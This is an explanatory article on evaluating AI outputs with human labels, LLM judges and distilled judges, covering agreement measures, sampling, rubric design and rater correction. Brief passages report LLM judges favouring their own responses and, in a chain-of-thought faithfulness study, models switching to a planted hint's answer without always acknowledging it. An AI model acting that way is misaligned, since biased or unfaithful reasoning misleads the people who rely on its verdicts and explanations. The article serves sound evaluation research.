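# Combining human labels, LLM judges and distilled models in AI evaluation

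## The three sources of labels and what each measures

To evaluate an AI system, a team takes a sample of its outputs and labels each one as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe, or better or worse than a rival's answer. A program can assign some of these labels by running code or comparing a number with a known answer. Most open-ended text can't be checked this way, so its labels have to come from judgement, which has three common sources. A *human label* is a verdict on one output by a person following a written rubric. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score or classify the outputs of an AI system. A *distilled judge* is a smaller model trained to reproduce the verdicts of an LLM judge, called its *teacher*.

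People are slow and expensive, but their verdicts define what the team is trying to measure. Automated judges stand in for them, and their value depends on their *fidelity*, which is how closely an automated verdict, or a rate computed from such verdicts, matches what the trusted human labels would give. Teams usually have a small *trusted human set* of carefully labeled items, against which they measure every automated judge, and a much larger set of automated verdicts. They combine the two to get an estimate that uses the larger set and still has a known error.

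### What goes in, what comes out, what goes wrong

A human labeller gets the rubric, the output and any context the rubric calls for, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. People get tired, misread things and judge borderline cases differently. Having several people label the same item averages out some of this variation, but it doesn't correct errors caused by a badly worded rubric, because everyone follows the same wording.

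An LLM judge gets much the same material in its prompt and returns text, and a script extracts the verdict from that text. The practice took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which compared the verdicts of OpenAI's GPT-4 with several thousand votes from experts and ordinary users. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The paper described three formats that are still standard: comparing two answers, grading one answer alone, and grading one answer against a reference solution.

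They also catalogued the LLM judges' errors, which differ in kind from human errors. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers and their order was then swapped, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. Padding a list with a reworded copy of itself fooled GPT-3.5 on 91% of the answers tested, but GPT-4 on only 9%. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials on mathematics questions, and in 3 of 20 when it had a reference solution. Biases like these push every similar item the same way, so averaging over more items doesn't remove them. The models have changed since 2023, but biases remain. Arena (2026), which runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reported in September that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

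A distilled judge has often learned the rubric in training. It takes the item and returns a label or a probability, usually with little explanation. It inherits its teacher's mistakes and adds others by imitating the teacher imperfectly. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared all three sources on the same 200 items. Each judged whether a model's step-by-step instructions contained a failure serious enough to stop the reader reaching the goal. Each person's agreement with the other labellers ranged from 84.7% to 88.5%. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 83.0% of items. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's verdicts matched the human majority on 80.5% and GPT-5 itself on 90.5%.

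The verdicts are binary, so wherever the student and teacher differed, exactly one of them matched the people. They differed on 19 of the 200 items, and the student was wrong on 12 of those and right on 7. The student therefore matched people on five fewer items than the teacher did, a difference well within sampling noise. Agreement with the teacher is a poor guide to agreement with people, because the 90.5% includes items that both models got wrong.

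### Cost and speed

The human labels in that study cost $3,600, or $18 per item for three opinions. GPT-5 could score 7,000 items for about $15, or a fifth of a cent each. Cost ratios vary a lot between settings. *SAGE* (2026), which describes LinkedIn's pipeline, reports relative costs of 154 for a person, 92 for the teacher and 1 for the distilled judge.

Stronger judges cost more. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgements, with a median wait of 1.89 seconds. JEV, a commercial "decision-only" model that returns label probabilities and no text, cost $0.044 for the same number, with a median wait of 0.15 seconds. Such models serve the same role in a pipeline as a distilled judge, whether or not they learned from one particular teacher. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 where the verdict is visible in the text, but fell 7 to 28 points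 behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work the answer out. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) also found that the best decision-only models trail GPT-5.6 by 10 to 12 points on long inputs.

Two automated judges may agree because they share a mistake, even when one costs far more than the other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges cost between 18 and 770 times as much as JEV, and the paper's subtitle describes the cheaper model as "Wrong in the Same Places".

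### An early system that joined the pieces

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first pipelines to combine generated training data, small judges and a few human labels. It evaluated retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a model answers from them. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, wrote questions and answers from the documents, including contradictory answers, and mismatched passages and answers provided more negative examples. Three small classifiers trained on this data checked whether the passage was relevant, whether the answer was supported by the passage, and whether the answer addressed the question. The pipeline then used a few hundred human labels to correct the classifiers' scores through prediction-powered inference (PPI), which subtracts a judge's average error, measured on human-labelled items.

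ARES trained its small judges on examples that a large model generated. The labels followed from how the pipeline made each example, not from the large model's judgments, so the small judges were not strictly distilled. But the division of labour was the same as in modern systems. With 300 human labels, ARES ranked nine mock systems more accurately than 1,350 human labels did alone, using 78% fewer labels. Its Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orderings are identical, was 0.08 higher on average. However, the small judges transferred poorly. After training on English questions, they reached a tau of only 0.33 on a multilingual benchmark and 0.28 on code.

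Saad-Falcon and colleagues used their human set both to decide when to stop training and to correct the scores. Other teams should avoid this, because it can make a judge's errors look smaller than they would be on fresh items. A *calibration set* is the part of the trusted human set that a team uses to estimate and correct a judge's errors. The team should never use it to train the judge or tune its prompt.

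Later systems have taken their training labels from different sources. Chang and colleagues used a frontier model's verdicts. Arena returned to human labels with AutoEval, a scoring system launched in July 2026 and built on a model trained on millions of human votes. That model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than the frontier LLM judges Arena tried. On models released after its training data ended, AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Few teams have millions of votes, so training a student model on a teacher model's labels remains attractive.

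### One table, seven measures

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its support assistant's conversations are defective. It draws 500 conversations at random, and people and an LLM judge each label all of them.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People: defective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| People: sound | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Total | 85 | 415 | 500 |

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
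|---|---|---:|
| Human defect rate | 50 / 500 | 10% |
| Judge's defect rate | 85 / 500 | 17% |
| Sensitivity: share of defective items the judge flags | 40 / 50 | 0.80 |
| Specificity: share of sound items the judge passes | 405 / 450 | 0.90 |
| Net detection rate: sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy: share of items on which judge and people agree | 445 / 500 | 89% |
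| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (0.890 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) | about 0.53 |

The human rate of 10% is an estimate of the *prevalence*, the true share of defective conversations in all traffic. With 500 labels, its *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value due to sampling, is about 1.3 percentage points.

Accuracy is the figure people quote most, but it is probably the least informative one here. A judge that passed every conversation would score 90%, beating the real judge while finding no defects. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. If people call 10% of items defective and the judge independently flags 17%, they agree by chance on 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83 = 76.4% of items. Kappa measures how far the judge's actual agreement goes from that level towards 100%, so the judge that passes everything gets zero. In *Reliability without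 Validity*, a study of 21 judges, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticise the field for validating judges on exact-match agreement, which doesn't correct for chance and overstates how well judges discriminate.

Kappa varies with prevalence. In a sample where half the conversations are defective, the same judge's kappa rises from 0.53 to 0.70, even with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The net detection rate is 0.70 in both samples. It is also the fraction of a change in the true defect rate that appears in the judge's rate. With these error rates, the judge's defect rate equals 10% plus 0.70 times the true one, so if true defects rise from 10% to 20%, the judge's figure rises from 17% to 24%.

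### Estimating a rate and deciding about one output

A judge can be good enough for estimating a rate across many outputs but useless for deciding what to do with a single output, or the reverse. A team may want a rate to find out what share of this month's conversations are defective, or whether the new version beats the old. It may also want to act on a single output, for example by reopening a ticket, blocking a reply or picking one draft out of four.

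A judge's mistakes bias a measured rate only to the extent that false flags and misses don't cancel out. The judge in the example wrongly flags 45 conversations and misses 10, and the 35 extra flags raise the rate from the true 10% to 17%. A judge with 10 false flags and 10 misses would get 20 verdicts wrong and still produce a rate of exactly 10%. Running the existing judge on a hundred times as many conversations would estimate the 17% more precisely but leave the error in place. Human labels can be used to measure the surplus of false flags and correct the rate for it.

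For a single conversation, the company needs to know how far to trust the flag. Only 40 of the 85 flags (47%) are right. If each flag triggers an apology and a refund, more than half go to customers who had no problem. But the same judge is quite useful if a flag only puts the conversation in a reviewer's queue, because the reviewer finds 40 of the 50 defects by reading 85 conversations instead of 500. Correcting the overall rate doesn't change any of these individual verdicts. A confidence score for each item does help, as does *escalation*, which means sending an item from a cheaper judge to a stronger judge or to a person.

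Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, used the same data to test LLM judges on individual verdicts and on overall comparisons between systems. Five current judges re-judged 4,000 pairs of answers from nine AI systems, where each pair had one vote from a Chatbot Arena user. Agreement on individual verdicts was low, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, picked the same overall winner as the voters in 22 of the 23 system comparisons where the votes were clear. Noise in single votes presumably explains part of the low kappa, and averaging over many votes removes that noise.

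Averaging over items cancelled out the errors of some judges but not others. Rank correlation with the human ordering ranged from 0.89 down to 0.17, and the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, was right on only 7 of the 14 comparisons where it reached a clear result, though this may be because it ran with reasoning switched off. Han and Kim had preregistered the hypothesis that rankings would hold up even where verdicts disagreed, and it failed. Human labels are needed to find out which judges' errors average out.

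A judge's scores can also correlate acceptably with reference scores overall but be poor at picking the best answer to a given prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choice would bring over random choice. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and two-thirds of comparisons were ties. On a separate set of matched pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. How a team should prompt and test a judge therefore depends on what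 it will use the judge for.

### Three classifiers, one dataset, three rates

Judges often differ in what they measure, as well as in the errors they make. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) gives an example from research on chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Researchers want to know whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it acknowledges what influenced the answer. Twelve models received multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion. For the 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, three classifiers labelled whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

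| Classifier | Share labelled faithful |
|---|---:|
| 38 text patterns that match explicit mentions of a hint | 74.4% |
| The same patterns, then a vote of three LLM judges on the cases they miss | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge | 69.7% |

The cases are identical, so sampling variation cannot explain the spread. Suppose the reasoning notes that a professor favours B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The text patterns count that as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reject it, because its task was to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and here the answer appears to come from the chemistry. On hints like this one, which invite flattery or deference to authority, the patterns-plus-panel method and Sonnet disagreed on 885 of 2,034 cases. In 883 of those, only the patterns-plus-panel method counted an acknowledgement. Kappa between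 the two was 0.06, compared with 0.42 for hints that exposed a grading rule.

The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. Anyone selecting a model for honest reasoning would therefore have chosen differently depending on the classifier. The Sonnet classifier cost $48.99 to run.

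Young had no human labels, so we can't tell from the data which of the three rates has the highest fidelity. Human labels could have settled this only if the rubric had specified whether "faithful" means that the reasoning mentions the hint or that the answer depends on it.

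## Collecting the trusted human labels

Later stages of the pipeline treat the human labels as the truth, so errors in the labels carry through to every result. The first step is to write the rubric, because labelers need a definition of a defect before they can identify defective conversations.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric has to specify what people judge, what evidence they use and how they handle awkward cases. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes Meta's rules for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. Reviewers judge whole conversations, because some of the worst defects, such as asking for information the customer has already given, don't show in any single reply. They check facts against the documents of the business the agent represents. Unfinished and invalid conversations have their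 own categories, so the agent isn't automatically marked as failing when a customer leaves halfway.

Asking labelers to choose between two answers, defective and sound, is safer than giving them a long scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The corpus's creators had cut the question about genocide from five answers to two after finding that the five steps didn't work as intended. Good agreement doesn't prove that a scale works. When Sachdeva and Boudol put the original questions to nine LLMs, the models agreed well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), even though its steps came out in the wrong order.

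Labelling will probably change a team's rubric, however carefully the team wrote it. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to build automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and 100 outputs to review. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but later required only that most entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They doubt that more time would prevent it, because people were fitting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model produces new outputs.

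One short session with nine people can't show whether criteria ever stabilise, but later reports from production also suggest that they keep changing. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes trained raters at Netflix working from expert-written guidelines. The raters still found explanations that met every compulsory criterion but read as confusing or odd, and the experts revised the guidelines when such a pattern recurred. At LinkedIn, according to *SAGE*, annotators flag cases where the written policy gives a grade that contradicts their intuition, and the product team then debates those cases.

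These teams still measure against written criteria, but they keep numbered versions of them. The support company could do the same by labelling a pilot batch of perhaps 50 conversations, revising the rubric, labelling the batch again and freezing the rubric as version 1. If a later version changes what counts as a defect, people have to relabel the old conversations, or the change in the rubric will look like a change in the assistant.

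### How many conversations to label

The basic sample is random, and every conversation in the period is equally likely to be included. Its size depends on which quantity the company needs to estimate. Sensitivity is usually the hardest to estimate precisely, because only the defective conversations can be used to measure it. For a sensitivity *s* measured on *d* defective conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*d*).

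The 500 random conversations included 50 defective ones, and the judge flagged 80% of them. The 95% margin of error on this sensitivity is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 11 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 69% to 91%. The margin for specificity is only 2.8 points because it is estimated from the 450 sound conversations. To measure sensitivity to within 5 points, the company needs 1.96² × 0.16/0.05² = 246 defective conversations, which means labelling 2,460 random ones at a defect rate of 10%. At the $18 per item that Chang and colleagues paid for three opinions, the labels would cost about $44,000 instead of $9,000.

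### Oversampling flagged conversations

The judge can help people find defects faster. Suppose it has scored all of the month's traffic and flagged 17% of it. The company then draws 250 conversations at random from the flagged pile and 250 from the rest. About 47% of the flagged conversations (118) and 2.4% of the others (6) turn out to be defective, so people have 124 defects to study. Drawing all 500 at random from all the traffic would have given them about 50.

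The raw counts from this sample overstate both the defect rate, at 25%, and the sensitivity, at 118/124, or 95%. Weighting each conversation by its pile's share of traffic divided by that pile's share of the sample corrects this. The weights are 0.17/0.5 = 0.34 for flagged conversations and 0.83/0.5 = 1.66 for passed ones. The 118 flagged defects then count as about 40 and the 6 passed ones as about 10, which restores the defect rate of 10% and the sensitivity of 80%.

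| Quantity | Margin with 500 random | Margin with 250 flagged and 250 passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defect rate (10%) | ±2.6 points | ±1.9 points |
| Share of flags that are right (47%) | ±10.6 | ±6.2 |
| Specificity (90%) | ±2.8 | ±1.1 |
| Sensitivity (80%) | ±11.1 | ±12.8 |

Most of the margins shrink, but the one for sensitivity grows, even though people have found more than twice as many defects. This is because the judge's misses are all among the conversations it passed, and the company now labels 250 of those instead of about 415. Each miss also has a large weight. If the sample happened to include 3 misses instead of 6, estimated sensitivity would be 89%, and with 9 it would be 73%. If a team forgot the weights when calculating the margin and treated its 124 defects as a random sample, it would report 7 points instead of nearly 13.

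If the company knows only whether the judge flagged or passed each conversation, it needs about 2,170 labels to bring the margin on sensitivity down to 5 points, even with the best division of labels between flagged and passed conversations. To reduce that number further, it needs a way to tell which passed conversations are likely to contain a defect the judge missed. Possible signs include a middling probability from the judge, a flag from a second judge, or another message from the customer the next day. People can label more of these conversations, as long as every other passed conversation keeps a known chance of selection.

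Weights can't correct for examples that didn't come from traffic. Netflix's benchmark began with about 900 labelled explanations, 54% of them failures, and it included examples written by experts and borderline ones generated by a language model. Such a set is useful for developing a judge because real failures are rare, but Kong and colleagues point out that scores on it don't measure defect rates on live traffic.

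### Labelling blind to the judge

Reviewers who see the judge's verdict first tend to be swayed by it, so comparing the judge with their labels partly compares it with itself. At Meta, the judge and the first reviewer label each conversation independently. A company that oversamples flagged conversations should also shuffle them in with the rest, so that reviewers can't tell which ones the judge flagged.

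Independence matters just as much when one group of people checks another. Late in the record Luo and Gao describe, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit labels on any dimension. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' error from that point as unmeasurable rather than zero.

### Why people disagree

At least two people should label all the conversations, or a good share of them, before anyone discusses the answers. Their kappa is a first measure of how well the rubric works. LinkedIn's team looks for kinds of search that annotators keep disagreeing on and checks whether the policy has a gap there. Overall agreement is less informative. Luo and Gao note that it can fall while the labels get better, because reviewers who pass almost everything agree easily and differ more once they start noticing defects.

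Even with a clear rubric, raters disagree on some items because more than one verdict is defensible. Suppose the assistant promises a refund "in a few days" and the policy allows seven working days. A reviewer might accept either "sound" or "defective", but the form takes only one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, prove that you can't tell from votes on such a form how many raters would have accepted both labels, unless the instructions say what to do in that case. For example, a 60–40 vote for "sound" could come from ten raters who are all certain, in which case 40% would accept "defective". It could also come from two who are certain the reply is sound and eight who find both labels reasonable and split evenly, in which case 80% would accept "defective".

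To see whether this affects the choice of judge, they ran eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks. The human data contained only single-choice votes, so they simulated the missing information by varying the share of people who chose the negative answer but would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in the judges. On one toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by ordinary agreement and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Mistral Small was best when judges were measured against every answer people would accept, and Claude's decisions to allow or block were 30% less consistent with people's. In the version Guerdan and colleagues published at NeurIPS, which covers nine models, the largest such loss is 31%.

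The size of that loss depends on the simulated humans, and it was small for much of the range. Choosing judges by comparing the full spread of votes worked almost as well as the new method until about 20–30% of the people who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. The easiest remedy is to write a tie-break rule into the rubric, such as counting a reply as defective if it could mislead a reasonable customer, or to add a third answer for conversations where both labels fit. For labels that already exist, Guerdan and colleagues found that rating 100 items both ways recovered most of the lost information.

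### Severe and lenient raters

People also differ in how strict they are, and a statistical correction can remove part of this difference. *Item response theory*, which testing companies use to score exams, treats each rating as depending on both the output's quality and the rater's habits. In the many-facet Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives score *k* rather than *k* − 1 equals the output's quality, minus the difficulty of the criterion, minus the rater's severity, minus a threshold for that score. If an average rater is equally likely to give an output 4 or 5, a rater one unit more severe chooses 5 over 4 only 27% of the time. Fitting the model to all the ratings at once estimates each output's quality, adjusted for rater severity. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking veterinary answers, combines its annotators' ratings of potential harm this way.

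*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to an OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources. The 6,312 ratings used seven-point scales for accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On the 371 summaries with two raters, weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale. The correction changed the ranking of the 19 sources considerably.

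Nobody has an independent record of which ranking is right, though. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also couldn't estimate a joint model, so they fit a separate one for each source. Their comparison therefore assumes that a given value means the same thing on all 19 scales.

Correcting for rater severity requires overlap between raters. If one person labels only Monday's conversations and another only Tuesday's, low scores on Monday could reflect either a severe rater or worse conversations, and the labels can't distinguish the two. The correction also requires a lasting identifier for each rater. Homan (2026) notes that standard evaluation datasets, which have three to five labels per item, usually lack one. Storing the identifier costs nothing, so the company should do it even if it has no plans to model severity.

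### Settling disputes

After measuring agreement, the team gives each disputed conversation a final label. Netflix uses the majority label from at least three raters. At Meta, when the judge and the first reviewer disagree, the conversation goes to a stronger reviewer, who sees both labels and the judge's reasoning. Senior annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them.

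Meta's method uses experts' time well, but it can overstate the judge's accuracy. In the support example, people and the judge disagree on 55 of the 500 conversations. If an expert reviews only those 55, every label the expert changes will then match the judge's, so the judge's measured accuracy can rise from 89% but cannot fall. Errors that people and the judge share go undetected in the other 445. When the labels will be used to measure the judge, it is safer to send experts the conversations that people disagreed on, along with a random share of the rest, and to hide the judge's verdicts throughout. The hard cases should stay in the set after expert review, because dropping them would overstate the judge's accuracy on real traffic.

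### Three sets for three purposes

The company keeps its 500 random conversations as the calibration set. It labels perhaps 200 more for tuning, including the pilot batch and many conversations with defects, and another 100 as an *anchor set*. The conversations and human labels in the anchor set stay fixed, and the judge scores them repeatedly to show whether it has changed. All conversations from the same customer should go in the same set. Otherwise near-copies could end up in different sets, which would then not be independent.

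Tuning on the calibration set can make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose the company tries 20 prompts on the same 50 defective conversations, and each prompt's true detection rate is 80%. Sampling noise gives each result a standard error of 5.7 points. If the prompts' errors were unrelated, the best of them would score about 90% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the company couldn't tell how much smaller without fresh labels. LinkedIn revised its policy, expert labels and judge together over four rounds, and kappa between the judge and the labels rose from 0.67 to 0.77. This is a sensible way to develop a judge, but the 0.77 doesn't estimate agreement on fresh searches, partly because LinkedIn moved some labels closer to the judge's when the judge exposed human mistakes.

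Anchors can't also serve as tuning examples, because a judge tuned on those conversations may keep getting them right while it gets worse on others. They also make a poor calibration set, because they have to stay fixed while a calibration set has to follow current traffic. Meta keeps a static set for testing new releases of its judge, separate from the reference labels it renews.

Labels can safely be used first for measuring and then for tuning, but once used for tuning, they can't serve as a fresh test. Netflix tests its judge on a weekly sample of about 300 explanations, then adds the sample to the pool for tuning the judge.

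### A few experts or many ordinary raters

When defects are rare, even a low rate of labelling error can make a judge's sensitivity look much lower than it is. Suppose 200 of 2,000 conversations are defective, the judge catches 80% of the defective ones, and raters mislabel 5% of both defective and sound conversations, independently of the judge. The raters correctly label 190 of the defective conversations but also call 90 sound ones defective. The judge flags 152 of the 190 and only 9 of the 90, so its measured sensitivity is 161/280, or 58%.

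This is a strong argument for experts, and routine reviewers can have error rates well above 5%. On one of Meta's agents, when reviewers working without the judge said the agent had completed its task, they were right only 51% of the time. LinkedIn chose a few hundred labels from experts on the product team over mass annotation. It also cites speed, since the experts can update the whole set within hours of a policy change.

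Ordinary raters can make up some of the difference by voting. If three of the raters above label each conversation and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the judge's apparent sensitivity recovers to 76%. Voting doesn't correct mistakes the raters share, and a handful of experts from one team may share blind spots too. A few hundred random labels also leave sensitivity uncertain by 11 points or more, whoever supplies them.

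*Forest vs Tree*, a study by Google researchers, examines how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and raters. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise it in *Building better AI benchmarks*. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, the researchers found that the usual three to five raters per item are too few, and they recommend at least ten. About 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the team divides them well. Measures based on a majority vote work better with many items and fewer raters each, whereas capturing the range of opinion takes more raters per item.

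The support company is checking conversations against its own policies, so it should pay trained reviewers, have experts settle disputes, and spread the labels over many conversations. If it wanted to know whether customers find the assistant's tone friendly, it would do better to ask many ordinary people, because its experts would have no special authority on that question.

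## Testing the LLM judge against human labels

The support company's LLM judge agrees with the human labels on 89% of the 500 random conversations. A judge that passed every conversation would agree slightly more often, because defects are rare. Its kappa would be zero, but kappa can also be the same for judges that behave very differently. Suppose a second, more cautious prompt flags only 25 conversations, 21 of them correctly.

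| Judge | Defects caught | Sound conversations flagged | Accuracy | Kappa | Net detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes everything | 0 of 50 | 0 of 450 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| The company's judge | 40 of 50 | 45 of 450 | 89% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Cautious judge | 21 of 50 | 4 of 450 | 93% | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The cautious judge has the best accuracy and ties on kappa, yet it misses more than half of the defects. The net detection rate reflects these misses, but it gives equal weight to the share of defects missed and the share of sound conversations flagged, although there are nine times as many sound conversations as defects. The cautious judge's flags are right 84% of the time, against 47% for the first judge, so the cautious judge would be the better choice if each flag triggered a refund. None of the three measures shows that the first judge puts the defect rate at 17% and the cautious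 one at 5%, when the human figure is 10%.

### Why a true change looks smaller

If *p* is the true defect rate, the judge flags some of the defective conversations and some of the sound ones:

judge's rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives:

judge's rate = (1 − specificity) + net detection rate × *p*

If the judge's error rates are stable, the first term is the same in both periods and cancels when they are compared. The measured change is then the true change multiplied by the net detection rate. If a new version of the assistant cuts defects from 10% to 8%, the measured rate falls from 17.0% to 15.6% with the company's judge, and from 5.0% to about 4.2% with the cautious judge.

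Luo and Gao use the net detection rate as their main measure at Meta, partly for this reason. They also point out that correcting a judge's raw rate means dividing by the net detection rate, so the variance of the corrected figure grows with one over the square of the net detection rate. But a judge that rarely flags anything also has a less noisy raw rate, so the net detection rate alone doesn't determine which judge needs less data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 10,900 conversations per version with its own judge, 10,200 with the cautious one and 3,200 with perfect labels.

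### Choosing a pass mark

Many teams pick a round number as the minimum score for a judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, screened 37 models with five prompts each, mostly on safety questions such as whether an answer encourages illegal activity. They required an F1 score above 0.9 from larger and proprietary models but accepted 0.85 from small ones, because small models are cheaper and faster. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity).

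A pass mark like 0.85 means little without knowing the mix of good and bad outputs in the test set. Biskupski and Kleber used roughly equal numbers of each, all labelled by one person. The support company's judge would score 0.84 on a set like that, almost passing, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it scores 0.59 on the company's 500 random conversations.

It is better to set the judge's pass mark by working backwards from the decision. Suppose the company wants its dashboard to show at least 60% of any true change in the defect rate. The judge's net detection rate must then be at least 0.60. The measured value is 0.70, but with only 50 defective conversations its 95% margin is 0.11, so the true value could be as low as 0.59. This sample therefore narrowly fails to show that the judge meets the pass mark. About 650 random conversations would be enough if the judge's error rates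 stayed the same. The company should write down the pass mark before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept 0.59 afterwards.

Anyone testing a judge has to decide how to count conversations for which it returns no usable output. Biskupski and Kleber dropped three OpenAI reasoning models because content filters blocked inputs that looked harmful, and rewrote their parser to handle Gemini 1.5 Pro's malformed output. Filters are likely to block the worst conversations most often, so excluding conversations without usable output can make a judge look better than it is.

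### Can the judge replace a reviewer?

Another approach is to ask whether the judge does as well as one more person would. People don't agree perfectly with each other either, so an accuracy of 80% may be poor on one task and as good as anyone can manage on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

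1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and the judge labels them too.
2. The tester sets one person aside. For each item, the tester works out how many of the remaining people agree with the judge, and how many agree with the absent person.
3. The tester counts the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
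4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the judge's lower cost.
5. The tester repeats this for each person and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained annotators and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Results sometimes differed within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, the models that could read images passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

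The test's yes-or-no result depends on the allowance, ε, which someone has to choose. Calderon and colleagues found that the models they examined failed almost everywhere when ε was below 0.05 and passed almost everywhere when it was above 0.3.

Rare defects are a bigger problem, because a judge that can't find any of them can still pass the test. Suppose three experts label 100 of the company's conversations, agree on every one and find 10 defects. A judge that approves every conversation ties with each expert on 90 and loses on 10. This 10-point gap is significantly smaller than the allowance of 20, so the judge passes. Something similar happened on a dataset of news summaries, where people gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral's small model passed on consistency because it also gave the top score very often, although its scores on the dataset as a whole had a correlation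 of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. If the 10 defective conversations together counted as much as the 90 sound ones, the gap for the judge that approves everything would be 50 points and it would fail.

A judge that passes the test can also still give a biased estimate of the defect rate. The company's real judge is wrong on 55 of 500 conversations. If its reviewers always agreed with each other, the gap would be 11 points and the judge would pass with an allowance of 0.15. Its estimated defect rate would still be 17% instead of 10%. The test measures only how often the judge does worse than a person, so a judge can pass even if its false flags and misses don't cancel out. The company would still need to correct the rate with its human labels.

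*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by some of the same researchers, handles two of these difficulties better. The original test needs the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced data rarely offers. The new test instead draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. This is repeated on many resampled sets of items, and the judge passes if the results show that it increases disagreement by less than 10%. The pass-everything judge fails badly, since replacing one of the three unanimous experts with it cuts alpha from 1 to 0.47.

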